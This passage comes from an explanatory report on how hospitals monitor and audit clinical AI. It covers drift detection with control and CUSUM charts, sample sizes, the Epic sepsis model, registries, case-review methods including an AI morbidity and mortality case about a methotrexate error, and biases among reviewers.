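Planted errors probably made the light look more accurate than it would be in a clinic, because there was no particular reason for the rating models to share them. If ChatGPT-5.1 made a mistake of its own, all three raters could be confident in the wrong recommendation, because one of them is the same model and the other two might have learned the same mistake from similar texts.

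### Errors that raise no warning

Every method here can miss an error that the system makes confidently and consistently. An output can be wrong even when the image is clear, the probability is high, repeated answers agree and other models give the same answer. When no warning appears, a clinician who is used to warnings may check the output less carefully than she would without a warning system.

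In a hypothetical example, a system makes 100 errors, and clinicians without warnings catch 40 of them. With warnings, they catch 80% of the errors that are flagged. The total number caught depends on how many errors are flagged and how carefully clinicians check outputs without a warning.

| Errors with a warning | Total caught if clinicians still catch 40% of the rest | Total caught if they catch only 10% of the rest |
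|---|---|---|
| 70 | 68 | 59 |
| 30 | 52 | 31 |

A warning system that flags 70 errors helps even if clinicians nearly stop checking the other outputs, but one that flags only 30 can leave patients worse off than having no warnings.

Nobody has measured how much scrutiny falls in practice, but there are signs that it does. Radiologists in the German breast screening study read mammograms much faster when the AI had tagged them as normal. Fang and colleagues warn that full agreement among their networks could give clinicians false confidence when the product is wrong.

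Developers could show only warnings and never reassurance, dropping the green light and the "increased confidence" category that the Stanford monitor uses. This may help somewhat, but clinicians will soon learn that an output without a warning is usually right. A hospital that introduces warnings should therefore also test its clinicians on known errors that trigger no warning, because they could be catching more of the flagged errors but fewer of the unflagged ones.

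## Monitoring an AI system's performance over time

An AI system's performance can decline without the change being visible in any single output. Suppose a hospital screens 500 people a month, five of whom have the disease, and the software's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. It then misses one patient a month instead of one every two months. If ten radiologists share the work, each encounters a miss about every ten months instead of every 20, and often learns of it only when the patient returns with symptoms. None of them could tell from their own cases that anything had changed. But over 7,000 examinations, the total would rise from about seven misses to about 14, and somebody who counted them all would have reason to investigate.

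The Mayo Clinic in the United States had a similar experience with software that outlines the arteries of the neck and brain on CT scans. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software often stopped without producing an outline. Specialists reported the failures one by one, and each case seemed unique. Only a yearly review of all the failures showed that many came from new scanners, whose images were often too large and whose slices were too thin for the software. Users could see when an outline was missing, but a wrong output that looks normal is harder to notice.

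### What can change

The patients may change. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) uses the term covariate shift for a change in the data the system receives, such as when a hospital starts treating more older people. Label shift means that the disease becomes more or less common. This changes the positive predictive value even if the software works as before. In the earlier screening example, halving the number of ill people would lower the positive predictive value from about 15% to about 8%.

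The link between findings and disease may also change, which is called concept drift. In the example from Véliz and colleagues, the factory's closure changed the link between postcode and disease. A shadow on a chest X-ray that suggested ordinary pneumonia in 2019 could mean COVID-19 a year later.

Equipment and coding can change while patients and diseases stay the same. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* tested models for diagnosing breast cancer from ultrasound measurements of tissue stiffness. After an update to the ultrasound machine's software, two of the models performed better and another performed worse, so a hospital can't assume that upgrading its equipment will also improve its AI. At the Mayo Clinic, somebody changed the text label on a type of MRI scan, and the scans stopped reaching the software that needed them.

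Finally, the AI itself may change when its developer releases a new version. A new prompt or record template can also change a language model's answers. Some hospitals use a second model, a "judge", to score the first one's answers, and the judge can change too. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends having the judge repeatedly score a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled. If its scores change, the judge has changed. But the fixed cases can't show whether the judge is still reliable for current patients, so clinicians also need to review new cases.

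*High Time for Pathology AI* treats a decline in performance as a risk rather than a certainty. It cites a study by Vela and colleagues, who found that performance had degraded in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset. The combinations came from several fields, so the figure doesn't indicate how many medical systems will get worse.

### Setting up a monitoring programme

A hospital needs a baseline before it can detect a decline in performance. The manufacturer's figures may not apply to local patients, so the hospital should run the software on its own past cases with known diagnoses, or on current cases with the output hidden from clinicians. It should also record the software version, the scanners in use and the mix of patients, because it will need these details to investigate any later change in performance.

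Sensitivity and specificity need to be monitored separately, since overall accuracy can stay high while misses double. Averages over many diseases or patient groups can also hide a problem. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied a model that detects 14 kinds of finding on chest X-rays. When they changed the share of patients from each hospital site, the average scores changed by less than 3%, but scores for individual findings changed more. The individual scores were also noisy, so a hospital that tracks all of them will get more false alarms.

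The hardest part of monitoring is collecting a reference standard. *One-class support vector machines for detecting population drift in deployed machine learning* describes direct tracking of accuracy as ideal but impractical, because it can mean following patients for years and paying for extra tests. Sometimes routine work produces the reference standard. For three of the Mayo Clinic's programs, specialists correct the software's outlines before anyone uses them, and the monitoring team keeps the corrected versions for comparison. To find missed diagnoses, a hospital also has to check some patients whom the software did not flag.

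The hospital can then plot its results on a control chart, a graph with limits that chance variation should rarely cross. Suppose a group of hospitals confirms a disease in 50 patients each month, and the software's baseline sensitivity is 90%, so it should miss about five of them. A common rule sets the limit three standard deviations above the expected number, so 12 or more misses would trigger an alarm. At the baseline sensitivity, chance alone would trigger an alarm in about one month in 300. But if sensitivity fell to 80%, the chart would raise an alarm in only about 29% of months.

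A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart usually detects such a fall sooner, because it adds up small excesses from month to month:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here Cₜ is the running total after month t, xₜ is the number of misses that month, and k is an allowance. A reasonable value for k is 7.5, halfway between the five misses expected at 90% sensitivity and the ten expected at 80%. The total never drops below zero, so a good period can't cancel out a later decline. Suppose the alarm sounds when the total exceeds 5.

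| Month | Misses among 50 patients | Misses minus 7.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 10 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 9 | 1.5 | 6.0 (alarm) |

The CUSUM chart raised an alarm after four bad months in a row, although no single month had the 12 misses needed to trigger the ordinary chart. With an alarm limit of 4, the CUSUM chart would have detected the decline a month earlier, but staff would have had more false alarms to investigate.

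### How many patients it takes

Most hospitals don't confirm 50 patients with the same disease every month. The number of patients with the disease that a hospital needs in order to detect a fall in sensitivity from p₀ to p₁ is approximately

n = [(z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

The value of z₁ depends on the risk of a false alarm the hospital will accept, and z₂ on the power, which is the chance of detecting a real fall. With a 5% risk in a one-sided test, z₁ is 1.645. With 80% power, z₂ is 0.842. For a fall from 90% to 80%, the formula gives [(0.494 + 0.337) / 0.1]², or about 70 patients. If 1% of the people examined have the disease, finding 70 takes about 7,000 examinations. The hospital that screens 500 people a month would need 14 months.

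| Change to detect | People with a known diagnosis | Examinations at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% | 70 ill | 7,000 |
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 85% | 250 ill | 25,000 |
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% in a group that makes up a tenth of patients | 70 ill in that group | 70,000 |
| Specificity falls from 95% to 90% | 150 healthy | About 150 |

A rise in false alarms shows up within weeks, while a rise in misses can go undetected for more than a year. These estimates assume that the hospital knows the baseline exactly. If it has to estimate the baseline from its own patients, it needs about 160 people with the disease before the change and another 160 after it.

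### What to do after an alarm

An alarm may be due to chance or to a change in how the hospital records diagnoses, so it makes sense to check the data before blaming the software. If the decline is real, the hospital can break the results down by scanner, site, patient group and software version to see where it started. Finding the cause matters because retraining a model won't help if somebody has mislabelled its scans. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) criticises most correction methods for applying a standard fix without looking for the cause.

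The Mayo Clinic's team, which runs 17 of its own programs, has adjusted, restricted and switched off software after such investigations. When the renamed MRI scans stopped reaching one program, its weekly runs dropped to zero. Staff ran it on request until the team updated the rules that select its scans. The team restricted the artery software to images no larger than 512 × 512 pixels with slices at least 0.5 mm thick, and began developing a new model for the new scanners. The restriction saved time because the software often ran for over an hour on the large images before failing. Specialists could outline the arteries from scratch in a median of 44 minutes, compared with 19 when correcting an AI outline. A third program, which outlines the prostate, stopped receiving scans after a change in the computer systems. The team retired it because another model could do the job.

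In all of these cases, the system failed to run. Cook and colleagues don't report catching a drop in output accuracy, which is much harder to detect.

*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting thresholds in advance for issuing a warning and for stopping the software, and keeping a way to return to an earlier version. Setting the thresholds in advance helps because switching off software is disruptive, and a department that relies on it will be tempted to wait for more data. But stopping is safer only if clinicians can do the work without the software. A program whose sensitivity has fallen to 80% may still detect cases that a hurried radiologist would miss.

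### Signals that don't require a diagnosis

Because diagnoses arrive slowly, many monitoring systems track changes in the input data, the share of positive outputs, or how often clinicians override the software. These figures are available immediately and inexpensive to collect, but they can change when performance doesn't, and vice versa.

The share of positive outputs is especially poor at revealing misses. In the earlier example of 10,000 people, the software flagged 585, of whom 90 were ill. If its sensitivity fell to 80%, it would flag 575. The change from 5.85% to 5.75% would probably go unnoticed, although the number of missed patients would have doubled. If instead the disease became twice as common and the software's accuracy stayed the same, it would flag 670 people, and the hospital might investigate a fault that didn't exist.

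Kore and colleagues tested whether changes in input data accompany changes in a model's performance, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken in Ontario between 2016 and 2020. One of their methods reduces each X-ray to 512 numbers and tests whether recent X-rays differ from older ones by more than chance would explain. Another applies the same test to the model's 14 output probabilities. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, the two methods combined detected the change, though with a delay, while the model's average AUROC stayed almost the same.

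This shows that a drift signal is not evidence of more errors. The AUROC measured performance on 14 general findings rather than on COVID-19, so it doesn't show that the model performed well on the new disease. A program extracted the reference labels from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can affect such labels too.

The combined test was also more sensitive to some changes than others. Replacing 5% of the recent X-rays with those of patients aged 18 to 35 triggered it, but for patients over 65 it took 30%. With samples of 500 X-rays, the test never detected an increase in the share of men. With 4,000, it detected one only after the researchers had replaced 40% of the sample. A small hospital might need months to take 4,000 X-rays.

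In other work, signals and performance changed together. In *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support*, a model's AUROC fell whenever its X-rays came from a different manufacturer's machine, a different age group or a different department, and a statistical test detected these changes. The signal was strongest for the change of manufacturer and weakest for the change of department. These were sudden switches to a new kind of image, which may explain why performance fell more than in the Ontario experiments.

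Kore and colleagues sensibly conclude that a drift signal should prompt a hospital to measure performance again. The signal can also show that the hospital is checking an outdated mix of patients. Suppose 8% of alerts for men and 20% of alerts for women are false, and the hospital checks 90 alerts for men and ten for women each month because that was once its mix of patients. It will find that about 9% of alerts are false. If the mix has since reversed, the true figure is about 19%, but the monthly check will still find about 9%.

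Some methods try to estimate accuracy without diagnoses. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* describes one called Average Thresholded Confidence. If a system was right on 90% of a set of labelled cases, developers find the confidence value that 90% of those cases exceeded. If only 82% of new cases exceed it, they estimate that accuracy has fallen to 82%. This works only if the system becomes less confident when it becomes less accurate, and many systems stay confident when they are wrong. Fang and colleagues propose using their five monitoring networks to track a commercial product over time, but a new scanner might cause errors in both the networks and the product.

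Override rates are hard to interpret because they depend on clinicians as well as software. If the software gets worse while clinicians check it less, the rate could stay the same. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) followed eight readers at two NHS trusts as they accepted or rejected the output of commercial chest X-ray software on 18 cases in each of ten sessions over three months. Agreement with the software stayed stable at one trust and rose at the other. Luis and colleagues interpret the rise as a possible sign of growing automation bias, but the study had no reference standard, so the readers could just as well have learned when the software was right.

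The same study used CUSUM charts to test whether the odds of a positive output had doubled or halved for each finding, after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Most findings stayed stable and a few charts raised an alarm. The researchers set the limits to give each chart about a 5% chance of a false alarm, so software that reports 20 findings, with two charts for each, would be expected to raise about two alarms by chance. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, whose platform they were testing, and the study used past X-rays rather than data from live care. The platform kept raw data for only 30 days, so the researchers lost the input and output data from one trust before they could analyse them.

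### When treatment makes a correct warning look wrong

Even a complete record of outcomes can mislead, because a good warning may prevent the outcome it predicts. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients would develop a complication if nobody intervened. The software flags 100 patients, including 40 of those 50. If clinicians treat everyone it flags and prevent half of the complications, the records will look like this:

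| | Without treatment | With treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Complications among the 100 flagged patients | 40 | 20 |
| Complications among the other 900 | 10 | 10 |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 67% |

The software made the same predictions in both columns. A hospital that got better at responding to warnings could therefore trigger its own drift alarm. Retraining the model on these records would be worse, because the model would learn that patients who need treatment are at low risk.

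Statisticians call this effect performativity, and *A global log for medical AI* (2025) cites work by Feng, Gossmann and Pennello on monitoring systems when it occurs. A hospital can avoid the problem by measuring performance while the output is hidden, but only before clinicians start using the system. Afterwards, it could limit the measurement to patients who received no treatment. Clinicians usually thought these patients were less ill, so the hospital would have to compare patients with similar predicted risks and assume that no unrecorded factor influenced who got treatment.

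Monitoring could also use a reference standard that treatment hasn't had time to alter, such as a blood test taken when the alert appears. Withholding a random share of alerts would give the clearest answer, but it is hard to justify once there is good evidence that the alerts help patients. It is easier to justify while nobody knows whether they do.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018. In 2021, Wong and colleagues published an independent test with poor results, including the AUROC of 0.63 mentioned earlier. Drift need not have been the cause, since the model may never have worked well on those patients. If so, a local baseline would have shown the problem from the start. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, external tests of the first version have produced AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse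 than chance, to 0.83.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists possible reasons for the poor results, including the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so an alert that relies on the order arrives too late to be much help.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. The 2026 study tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The old version kept running silently, so the two could be compared on the same patients. The new version did better in all four systems, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

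| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, new version | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which it flags 60% of septic patients | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second row strongly supports local testing. If Michigan had copied Emory's alert threshold of 37, the model would have flagged far fewer septic patients there than the intended 60%. Even with the right threshold, it missed 40% of septic patients, and at least 74% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The figures also exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 10% to 30% of septic patients, depending on the site.

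Wong and colleagues also checked whether the model recognized sepsis before the clinicians did. The AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only the scores from before anyone had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. When the model identified a septic patient, it was typically between 1.4 and 7.1 hours earlier than the clinicians.

Treatment could have distorted these results in the model's favour. The study's definition of sepsis requires organ dysfunction and a suspected infection, which means that clinicians took a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics. If a false alert prompts them to do both for a patient whose organ dysfunction has another cause, the alert will appear correct in the records. Sepsis rates stayed similar after the new version arrived, so there is no sign that this happened often, or that the alerts prevented many cases.

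Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### Which hospitals monitor their systems

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) analysed a 2024 survey with answers from 2,174 hospitals. Among the hospitals that used predictive models, 65.6% had tested most or all of them for accuracy on local data, and 53.3% monitored most or all of them after deployment. About a third (32.6%) neither tested most of their models for accuracy or bias nor monitored most of them after deployment.

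These figures may be too favourable, because hospitals described their own practice and only about half of those invited took part. "Monitoring" could also mean anything from counting how often a program runs to checking its output against diagnoses. Hospitals now have much more AI to monitor. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026), based on a survey of just over two dozen health system leaders, still found significant gaps in validation and testing.

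Luis and colleagues attribute weak monitoring partly to a lack of computer systems and specialist staff, and partly to uncertainty about who is responsible. The American College of Radiology (2026) has tried to address this with a practice parameter, which recommends that departments using imaging AI keep a list of their AI tools and versions, test each tool locally before using it, monitor it for drift, and decide in advance when to stop using it. Departments can earn a certificate for following such practices. According to Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*, 22 health systems with 965 facilities had joined that scheme.

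Registries can help with the shortage of cases by pooling data from many hospitals. If 20 hospitals each screen 500 people a month, together they reach 7,000 examinations in about three weeks, while one hospital alone would need 14 months. Registries can also help narrow down the cause of a decline in performance. A decline at one hospital suggests a local problem, such as a new scanner, while a decline at every hospital after an update suggests a problem with the software. Not all registries collect the necessary data. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes the registries of the British colleges for radiologists and ophthalmologists as directories of products.

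The American College of Radiology launched the Assess-AI registry in November 2024 to monitor how AI performs in practice. It covers 12 uses, including the detection of brain bleeds and blood clots in the lungs. A language model extracts the diagnosis from each radiologist's report, and the registry compares it with the AI's output. Hospitals can compare their rates of agreement with national figures and investigate individual disagreements. The registry updates the rates monthly, according to the *Assess AI Report User Guide*.

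A registry that compares the AI's output with the radiologist's report avoids the cost of a separate reference standard, but the radiologist may have seen the output before writing the report. Suppose the software misses 20 of 100 patients' brain bleeds, and radiologists accept all 80 of its correct findings. If they read carefully and find 16 of the 20 missed bleeds, the registry records 84% agreement on these patients. If they come to rely on the software and find only six, agreement rises to 94%, while the number of bleeds that nobody finds rises from four to 14. Investigating the disagreements would not uncover those 14, because the registry counts them as agreements.

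## Auditing cases after the decision

A registry that compares software with radiologists' reports counts a brain bleed that both missed as an agreement. To find such errors, someone has to review individual patients and work out from scratch what was wrong with them. Hospitals did this long before they had AI, through clinical audits, in which staff compare past decisions with a standard. Staff can judge the decisions by what later turned out to be true, so they don't need to follow the doctor's or the software's reasoning.

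Suppose a hospital audits its use of software that looks for brain bleeds on CT scans.

1. Staff set a standard, for example that radiologists and software together should miss no more than 2% of bleeds.
2. They draw a sample of last year's scans.
3. They establish the truth about each scan and compare it with the original report.
4. They look for causes. Most of the misses turn out to be night-time scans that the software had left unmarked.
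5. The department changes its practice, so that a second radiologist rereads unmarked night scans the next morning.
6. A year later, staff draw a new sample to find out whether the change worked.

A control chart can reveal that misses have become more common, but staff usually have to look at the cases to find out why.

### Adapting the reviews hospitals already hold

When breast screening programmes review interval cancers, radiologists reopen the last screening mammogram and decide whether the cancer was invisible, subtle or plain to see. If AI was used, they also need to know what it did, because the remedy can depend on it. If the software marked the tumour and the radiologists dismissed the mark, the problem lies in arbitration. If the software rated the mammogram as low risk, so that only one radiologist read it, the programme may need to change which cases get a second reading.

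Reviewers need the AI's output from the day of the screening. The cancer may appear two years later, when the hospital has installed a new version of the AI, and running that version on the old mammogram won't show what the radiologists saw. Interval cancer review covers only misses, so a programme needs a separate sample to study false alarms.

In radiology peer review, a radiologist who opens an old scan to compare it with a new one also scores her colleague's report on the old scan. In peer learning, radiologists instead share instructive mistakes, which the department discusses without scores or blame. If a reviewer sees the same software output her colleague saw, she may overlook the same nodule for the same reason, and the department will record an agreement. The software should therefore hide its output until she has judged the old scan. Departments can also learn what the software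 gets wrong by collecting the errors that radiologists caught. Ordinary peer review misses these errors because the final report was right.

At morbidity and mortality meetings, clinicians reconstruct the case of a patient who died or was harmed and look for causes in the way the hospital works. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version for AI that also covers near misses. Reviewers follow the case from the patient's data through the AI's output and the clinician's interpretation to the effect on the patient. They then classify it by the condition that exposed the weakness, the process that created the risk, the effect on care, and the remedy.

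In one of the five cases, a woman with rheumatoid arthritis asks a new doctor to renew her methotrexate. Her old records give the dose but not how often she takes it, and the label on her pill bottle reads "daily". Patients with arthritis normally take methotrexate once a week, and a daily dose can be fatal. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 recommended renewing the daily prescription. The reviewers identified the incomplete records as the trigger and the model's acceptance of the wrong label as the process. Their remedies included a fixed rule that checks the frequency of every methotrexate prescription and a pharmacist's review of high-risk renewals. They could choose both remedies without knowing how the model reached its recommendation.

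Two reviewers agreed on all four points in all five cases. This is weak support for the method, because both had helped write it, and the intake form for each illustrative case already described what had gone wrong. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the method prospectively. They also warn that clinicians are more likely to report a near miss if they recognise that AI was involved. A doctor who never suspected the software won't bring the case to a meeting, so a hospital can't estimate the software's error rate from the cases that doctors bring.

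### The record an audit needs

Auditors need eight items for each case, and hospitals tend to have only some of them.

| Item | What auditors can determine with it | Is it likely to be on file? |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Whether the software had the right information | Scans, yes; prompts and the data behind a risk score, often not |
| Software version and settings | Whether the version now in use could make the same error | Often not |
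| Output | What the clinician saw | Sometimes |
| Time the output appeared | Whether it came before the decision | Rarely |
| First judgement | Whether the clinician changed her mind | Rarely |
| Final decision | What the clinician did | Yes |
| Reason for an override | Whether she had evidence that the software lacked | Rarely |
| Outcome or other reference standard | Who was right | For some patients, mostly those who had further tests |

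The times of the alert and the doctor's order are easy to overlook. If a doctor ordered antibiotics at 13:50 and a sepsis alert appeared at 14:10, the alert didn't prompt the order, but a record with only the date wouldn't rule that out.

Recording the clinician's first judgement makes the biggest difference to finding errors. In the earlier example of 100 X-rays, the software made 15 errors, ten of them among the 35 cases where its answer differed from the radiologist's first judgement. She then adopted the software's answer in 27 of those 35 cases. A hospital that kept only final decisions would therefore see eight disagreements, containing three of the errors. The seven cases in which she replaced a right answer with the software's wrong one would look like agreements. Li and Wang recommend examining such changes as well as the useful corrections.

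Missing items are hard to recover later. A language model can answer the same prompt differently the next day, and the monitoring platform that Luis and colleagues tested kept raw data for only 30 days, too short a time to help investigate a cancer that appears two years later. According to Mui and colleagues, prompts, logs and version numbers are most likely to be unavailable when a vendor controls the tool or updates it often, or when clinicians use a tool the hospital hasn't approved. They propose that clinicians supply only the clinical facts and leave the technical details to investigators. If the logs don't exist, reviewers should proceed anyway and treat their absence as a fault for the hospital to fix.

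### Errors that nobody disagreed about

Reviewing every disagreement between clinicians and software finds errors quickly but doesn't give a reliable count of them. For example, a hypothetical hospital with 10,000 cases reviews all 300 disagreements and a random 200 of the 9,700 agreements.

| | Cases | Reviewed | AI errors found | Estimated AI errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 300 | 300 | 60 | 60 |
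| Agreements | 9,700 | 200 | 2 | 97 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 62 | 157 |

Two errors in a sample of 200 agreements is a rate of 1%, which suggests about 97 errors among all 9,700 agreements. If the hospital had reviewed only the disagreements, it would have found 60 of about 157 errors, or 38%, and concluded that the software was wrong in 0.6% of cases instead of 1.6%. It would have missed the roughly 97 errors that no clinician had caught.

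The estimate of 97 is rough because it rests on only two errors. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate among agreements runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%, or from 12 to about 350 shared errors. The disagreements could therefore contain anywhere from 15% to 83% of all the errors.

If the 200 agreements had contained no errors at all, the hospital still couldn't conclude that there were none. When the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no error in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

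p = 3/n

If an audit of 200 cases finds no errors, the error rate could still reasonably be as high as 1.5%, which would mean as many as 145 errors among the 9,700 agreements. Finding no errors in 600 cases would lower the maximum to about 48 errors.

Auditors can find more errors for the same effort by sampling heavily where they expect trouble, but they then have to weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose that in 1,000 of the 9,700 agreements, the software's score fell just short of its threshold for raising a flag. The hospital reviews 100 of these and finds five errors, then reviews 100 of the other 8,700 and finds one. The estimate is 50 errors in the first group and 87 in the second, for a total of 137. Pooling the two samples, which contain six errors in 200 cases, would give an estimate of 291, more than twice as many.

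### Patients whose diagnosis nobody confirmed

The hospital in that example could establish the truth about every case it sampled. Often, however, the truth is known only for patients who had a biopsy or an operation, and the software's output may have influenced who had one. Li and Wang describe this problem, called partial verification, in software that assesses thyroid lumps. Surgeons remove only a minority of lumps, so an audit based on surgical results leaves out everyone else.

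Suppose 1,000 patients each have a lump, 100 of the lumps are cancerous, and the software has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Surgeons operate on 90% of the patients it flags and 10% of the others.

| | All 1,000 patients | The 308 who had surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 80 of 100 | 72 of 74 |
| Benign lumps not flagged | 720 of 900 | 72 of 234 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 97% |
| Specificity | 80% | 31% |

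The surgical records give the false impression that the software misses almost no cancers and raises far too many false alarms. A hospital that made the software less sensitive in response would miss more cancers.

Auditors can try to correct for this by weighting. Each unflagged patient who had surgery stands for ten such patients, so the two missed cancers become 20, and the estimated sensitivity returns to 80%. But two patients are very few to base an estimate on, and the calculation assumes that the surgeons picked the 10% at random, when they would actually pick lumps that worried them for other reasons. Li and Wang accept weighting only if the hospital has credible data on why patients had surgery, and they want auditors to follow up the patients who didn't. Follow-up takes years, because a slow-growing thyroid cancer may cause no trouble for a long time.

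### The medical algorithmic audit

Sampling can reveal how often software errs, but auditors have to search deliberately for its failure modes, the conditions under which it errs repeatedly. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure for this search, adapted from one that Raji and colleagues devised for AI in general. Its main example is an audit by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues of software that detects hip fractures on X-rays.

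The auditors first write down what the software is for and what it should achieve. The hip software should find fractures near the top of the thigh bone so that patients reach an orthopaedic ward and surgery sooner. Next, the auditors map the path from the X-ray machine to the treatment decision and list what could go wrong at each step. They then use failure modes and effects analysis, a method from engineering, to rank these failures by how severe they would be, how often they would happen and how likely somebody would be to detect them in time.

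In the hip audit, the auditors scored severity from 1 (no injury) to 4 (possible injury or death) and frequency from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). They left out the detection score because staff could not easily have detected most of the failures during normal work, so nearly every risk would have scored the same. The resulting scores only rank the risks, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating any particular score as safe.

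The auditors then collect the documents and data they need. They rarely get access to the model's code, but Liu and colleagues think auditors can get most of the benefit by submitting new cases and reading the outputs. The training data are also a low priority, since a network can make almost no errors on them and still do badly in a hospital. Next, the auditors test the software in three ways.

In **exploratory error analysis**, the auditors look for features that the software's errors have in common. In the hip audit, X-rays with abnormal bones or joints, such as those of patients with Paget's disease, appeared repeatedly among the errors. The auditors then labelled every such X-ray in the dataset and found that the software was wrong on 50% of them, compared with 2.5% overall. The software had also missed an extremely obvious fracture, an error that a radiologist would not think to guard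 against.

In subgroup testing, auditors choose groups of patients in advance and measure the model's performance in each. Grouping by age, sex or hospital is easy because the data are already on file. Other groupings require clinical knowledge and extra labelling. Liu and colleagues describe a model for detecting a collapsed lung that had an AUROC of 0.87 overall, but 0.94 among patients with a chest drain and 0.77 among those without one. Chest drains are used to treat collapsed lungs, so the model did better on patients whose doctors already knew the diagnosis than on those who still needed a diagnosis. Testing many small groups will turn up some differences by chance, so auditors need to confirm any finding in a larger sample.

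In adversarial testing, auditors change the input and see whether the output changes when it shouldn't. DeGrave and colleagues tested a model that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays and found that the left and right markers on the film and the position of the patient's shoulders could mislead it. These tests can expose a model that gets the right answer for a bad reason. Liu and colleagues count such answers as errors too, because the model is likely to fail once the marker changes.

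Finally, the auditors decide what to do. The developer can retrain the model or move its threshold. The hospital can't change the model, but it can require a human check for some patients, stop using the software on them, or withdraw it. For the hip software, the suggested remedy was to monitor patients with deformed hips and to exclude them if the problem proved real. Exclusion works only if staff can recognise such patients before the software reads the X-ray, and the excluded patients shouldn't get worse care.

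Few audits of this kind have published results. The hip audit took place before any clinical use, and the editorial *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022) reports that the audit also found a drop in sensitivity at the threshold chosen in advance. In *The Medical Algorithmic Audit*, Kale, Liu and Denniston (2022) describe a plan to audit DERM, a skin cancer triage system in use at University Hospitals Birmingham, and to interview the people involved about whether the audit helped them detect safety problems. That would be a more useful test, but the plan contains no findings. *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is also a protocol, for a review of how randomised trials have looked for errors and harm.

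The best-known success came from a simpler audit. Obermeyer and colleagues used the records of 49,618 primary care patients to study a commercial algorithm that selects patients for extra care. Sánchez explains that the algorithm used past spending to estimate illness. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm selected too few Black patients. No clinician could have noticed this from her own patients. The auditors found it by comparing the algorithm's scores with a separate measure of illness in each group.

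An audit may also make software look worse than clinicians only because nobody has counted the clinicians' errors. Liu and colleagues note that hospitals don't routinely measure clinicians' accuracy at most tasks, with exceptions such as the British screening programmes for breast cancer and diabetic eye disease.

### How reviewers get it wrong

Hindsight is the most familiar cause of auditors' mistakes. A radiologist who knows that a woman developed cancer in her left breast will look hard at that breast on the old mammogram, and may find a shadow that no reasonable reader would have acted on. The estimate that radiologists could see 20% to 25% of interval cancers on previous mammograms may therefore be too high. To reduce this bias, auditors can mix the old mammograms with those of women who stayed well and ask reviewers to read them all without knowing which is which. If reviewers flag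 30% of the mammograms from women with interval cancer but also 10% of those from women who stayed well, some of the flags in the first group reflect ordinary suspicion rather than missed tumours.

Reviewers who know what the AI concluded may anchor on its answer or, if they have met to discuss an AI failure, be too ready to find one. AHRQ warns that clinicians scrutinise an output less thoroughly when it matches what they already suspect, and auditors may well do the same.

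Experts also disagree about the correct answer. Suppose three experts judge 1,000 scans without conferring, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Their majority verdict will be right on about 972. If the software is right on 970, it and the panel will disagree on about 56 scans, and the panel will be wrong on about 27 of those. A hospital that treated the panel's verdict as correct would count almost twice as many software errors as there were. Real experts tend to find the same scans hard, so their majority would be less accurate than this.

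A reasonable procedure deals with these problems in order:

1. Two or three reviewers judge each case separately. They have the information that was available at the time, but not the AI's output, the original decision or the outcome.
2. If they disagree, they discuss the case or consult another expert. If it stays unresolved, they label it uncertain instead of forcing a verdict.
3. The auditors compare the verdicts with later evidence, such as a biopsy, where it exists.
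4. Only then do the reviewers see the AI's output and the clinician's decision and discuss what caused any error.

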